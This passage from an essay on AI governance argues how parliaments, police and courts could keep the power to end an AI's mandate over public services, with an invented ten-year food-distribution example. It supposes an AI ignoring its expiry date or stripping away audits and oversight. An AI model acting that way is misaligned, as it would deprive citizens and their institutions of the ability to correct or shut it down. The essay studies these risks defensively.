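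Parliament can use its control of the budget to enforce a refusal. Even an AI that ignored its expiry date would need electricity, new chips and grain, and parliament could stop paying for them. This works only if people can stop the payments without the AI. If the AI also runs the treasury's software, parliament would have to rely on it to cut off its own funding.

As a last resort, somebody may have to enter a data centre by force and shut it down. The police and army would need human commanders, who wouldn't really control their forces if they relied on the AI to locate them. The forces would also have to be able to get fuel, maps and orders without the AI's help.

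Human control of the AI brings back the older danger of one person ruling alone. A president who commands the army and can also switch off the AI could use both powers to do this, so different people have to hold them. Parliament might control the money, the government might control the police, and the courts might have the final say on what is legal, with each able to stop the others. Hurwicz thought this kind of circle could keep guardians honest.

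### Taking food distribution back after ten years

Suppose a country keeps all these powers and hands food distribution to an AI. Ten years later, the AI's authority comes up for renewal, and parliament is unhappy with how it treats remote villages. The following invented figures illustrate what a vote against renewal would involve.

Before the AI took over, 1,000 officials kept the ration lists and planned deliveries. The government then gave them other work and didn't replace those who left. If a tenth of the remaining officials leave each year, 349 are still there after ten years, and none of them has planned a delivery in that time.

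Their old lists are not much use either, because people have moved, died, had children and found jobs. If 7% of the entries go out of date each year, only 48% are still right after ten years. The AI has current records, but officials need to be able to read them without the AI. A contract that gives the supplier rights over the software could get in the way, as Telangana's did when Amnesty International tried to audit the state's system.

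Some of the skill survives outside the government. Lorry drivers still know which crossings flood, and shopkeepers know which customers are struggling. But the government lacks people who can decide which of 500 villages should get the last 40 lorries, and what to do when two villages report the same shortage but only one is telling the truth.

The biggest problem is the time it would take to replace the AI. If the shops hold enough grain for 30 days and training new officials takes six months, people would go hungry for about five months. Parliament would therefore vote to renew the AI's mandate, however unhappy it was. In practice, the country would have lost the power to revoke the AI's authority, without the AI having to threaten anyone or break any rule.

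The Dutch gave up SyRI, a fraud detection algorithm, more easily because hardly anything depended on it. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that five cities asked for an analysis in SyRI's first five years and that only two of the projects went ahead. According to research by the newspaper De Volkskrant, none of these analyses detected any new fraud. The ruling against SyRI is good evidence that a court can stop an opaque system, but weak evidence that anyone could stop one that a country relies on for its food.

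A government that wants to remain able to take decisions back from the AI has to accept some inefficiency from the start. Officials could run a different tenth of the country without the AI each year, so that some of them always had recent experience. If they delivered a fifth less food there than the AI would have, the country as a whole would receive 2% less. The state could also require a readable copy of the ration list every month and store it where the AI can't alter it.

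The officials wouldn't have to match the AI in an emergency. With an up-to-date list, they could send the same amount of grain per person until they learned to do better. In the example of the two villages, the remote villagers would still eat, but their ration would fall from 0.71 of a sack to 0.5, which is a serious loss.

The design of the system also affects how well people could manage without it. Food banks in the Feeding America network decide what to bid for, so they would still know what they needed if the central computer failed. If the system told each food bank what it was getting, they would gradually lose that knowledge.

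### How much of the benefit is left?

An AI under all six limits may still make thousands of decisions a day that bind the public, but it isn't a ruler, because it acts within a mandate that people can enforce and end.

An AI ruler could remove the milder limits, such as audits and a second system to check the first, whenever they restricted it. A supporter of AI rule who prefers to add only these limits therefore could not rely on them.

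Even with these limits, AI could still provide much of what people hope to gain from it. The food system could still plan routes overnight, detect spoiled grain and apply the same rule to the headman's brother as to everyone else. With a four-year mandate, it could also refuse a minister's request for extra sacks for his home district before an election, much as a central bank can refuse a minister's request for lower interest rates.

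Under these limits, the AI could not overrule people when they are wrong. If the council vetoes five of the AI's 50 road schemes, as in the earlier example, and the AI is right about all five, the vetoes allow ten injuries a year that the schemes would have prevented, which is a tenth of the total benefit.

But the AI might be wrong about one of the five schemes. If that scheme would have caused eight injuries because the AI had misjudged how children cross the road, the five vetoes make no difference to the total number of injuries. If it would have caused more than eight, the vetoes have prevented injuries overall, even though the council was wrong about the other four schemes.

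Whether the limits do more good than harm therefore depends on how often the AI makes serious mistakes that people can catch. To be sure that it makes no such mistakes, and that every veto, appeal and district run by people is a waste, someone would need figures from people who had checked the AI's decisions and had been free to report errors.
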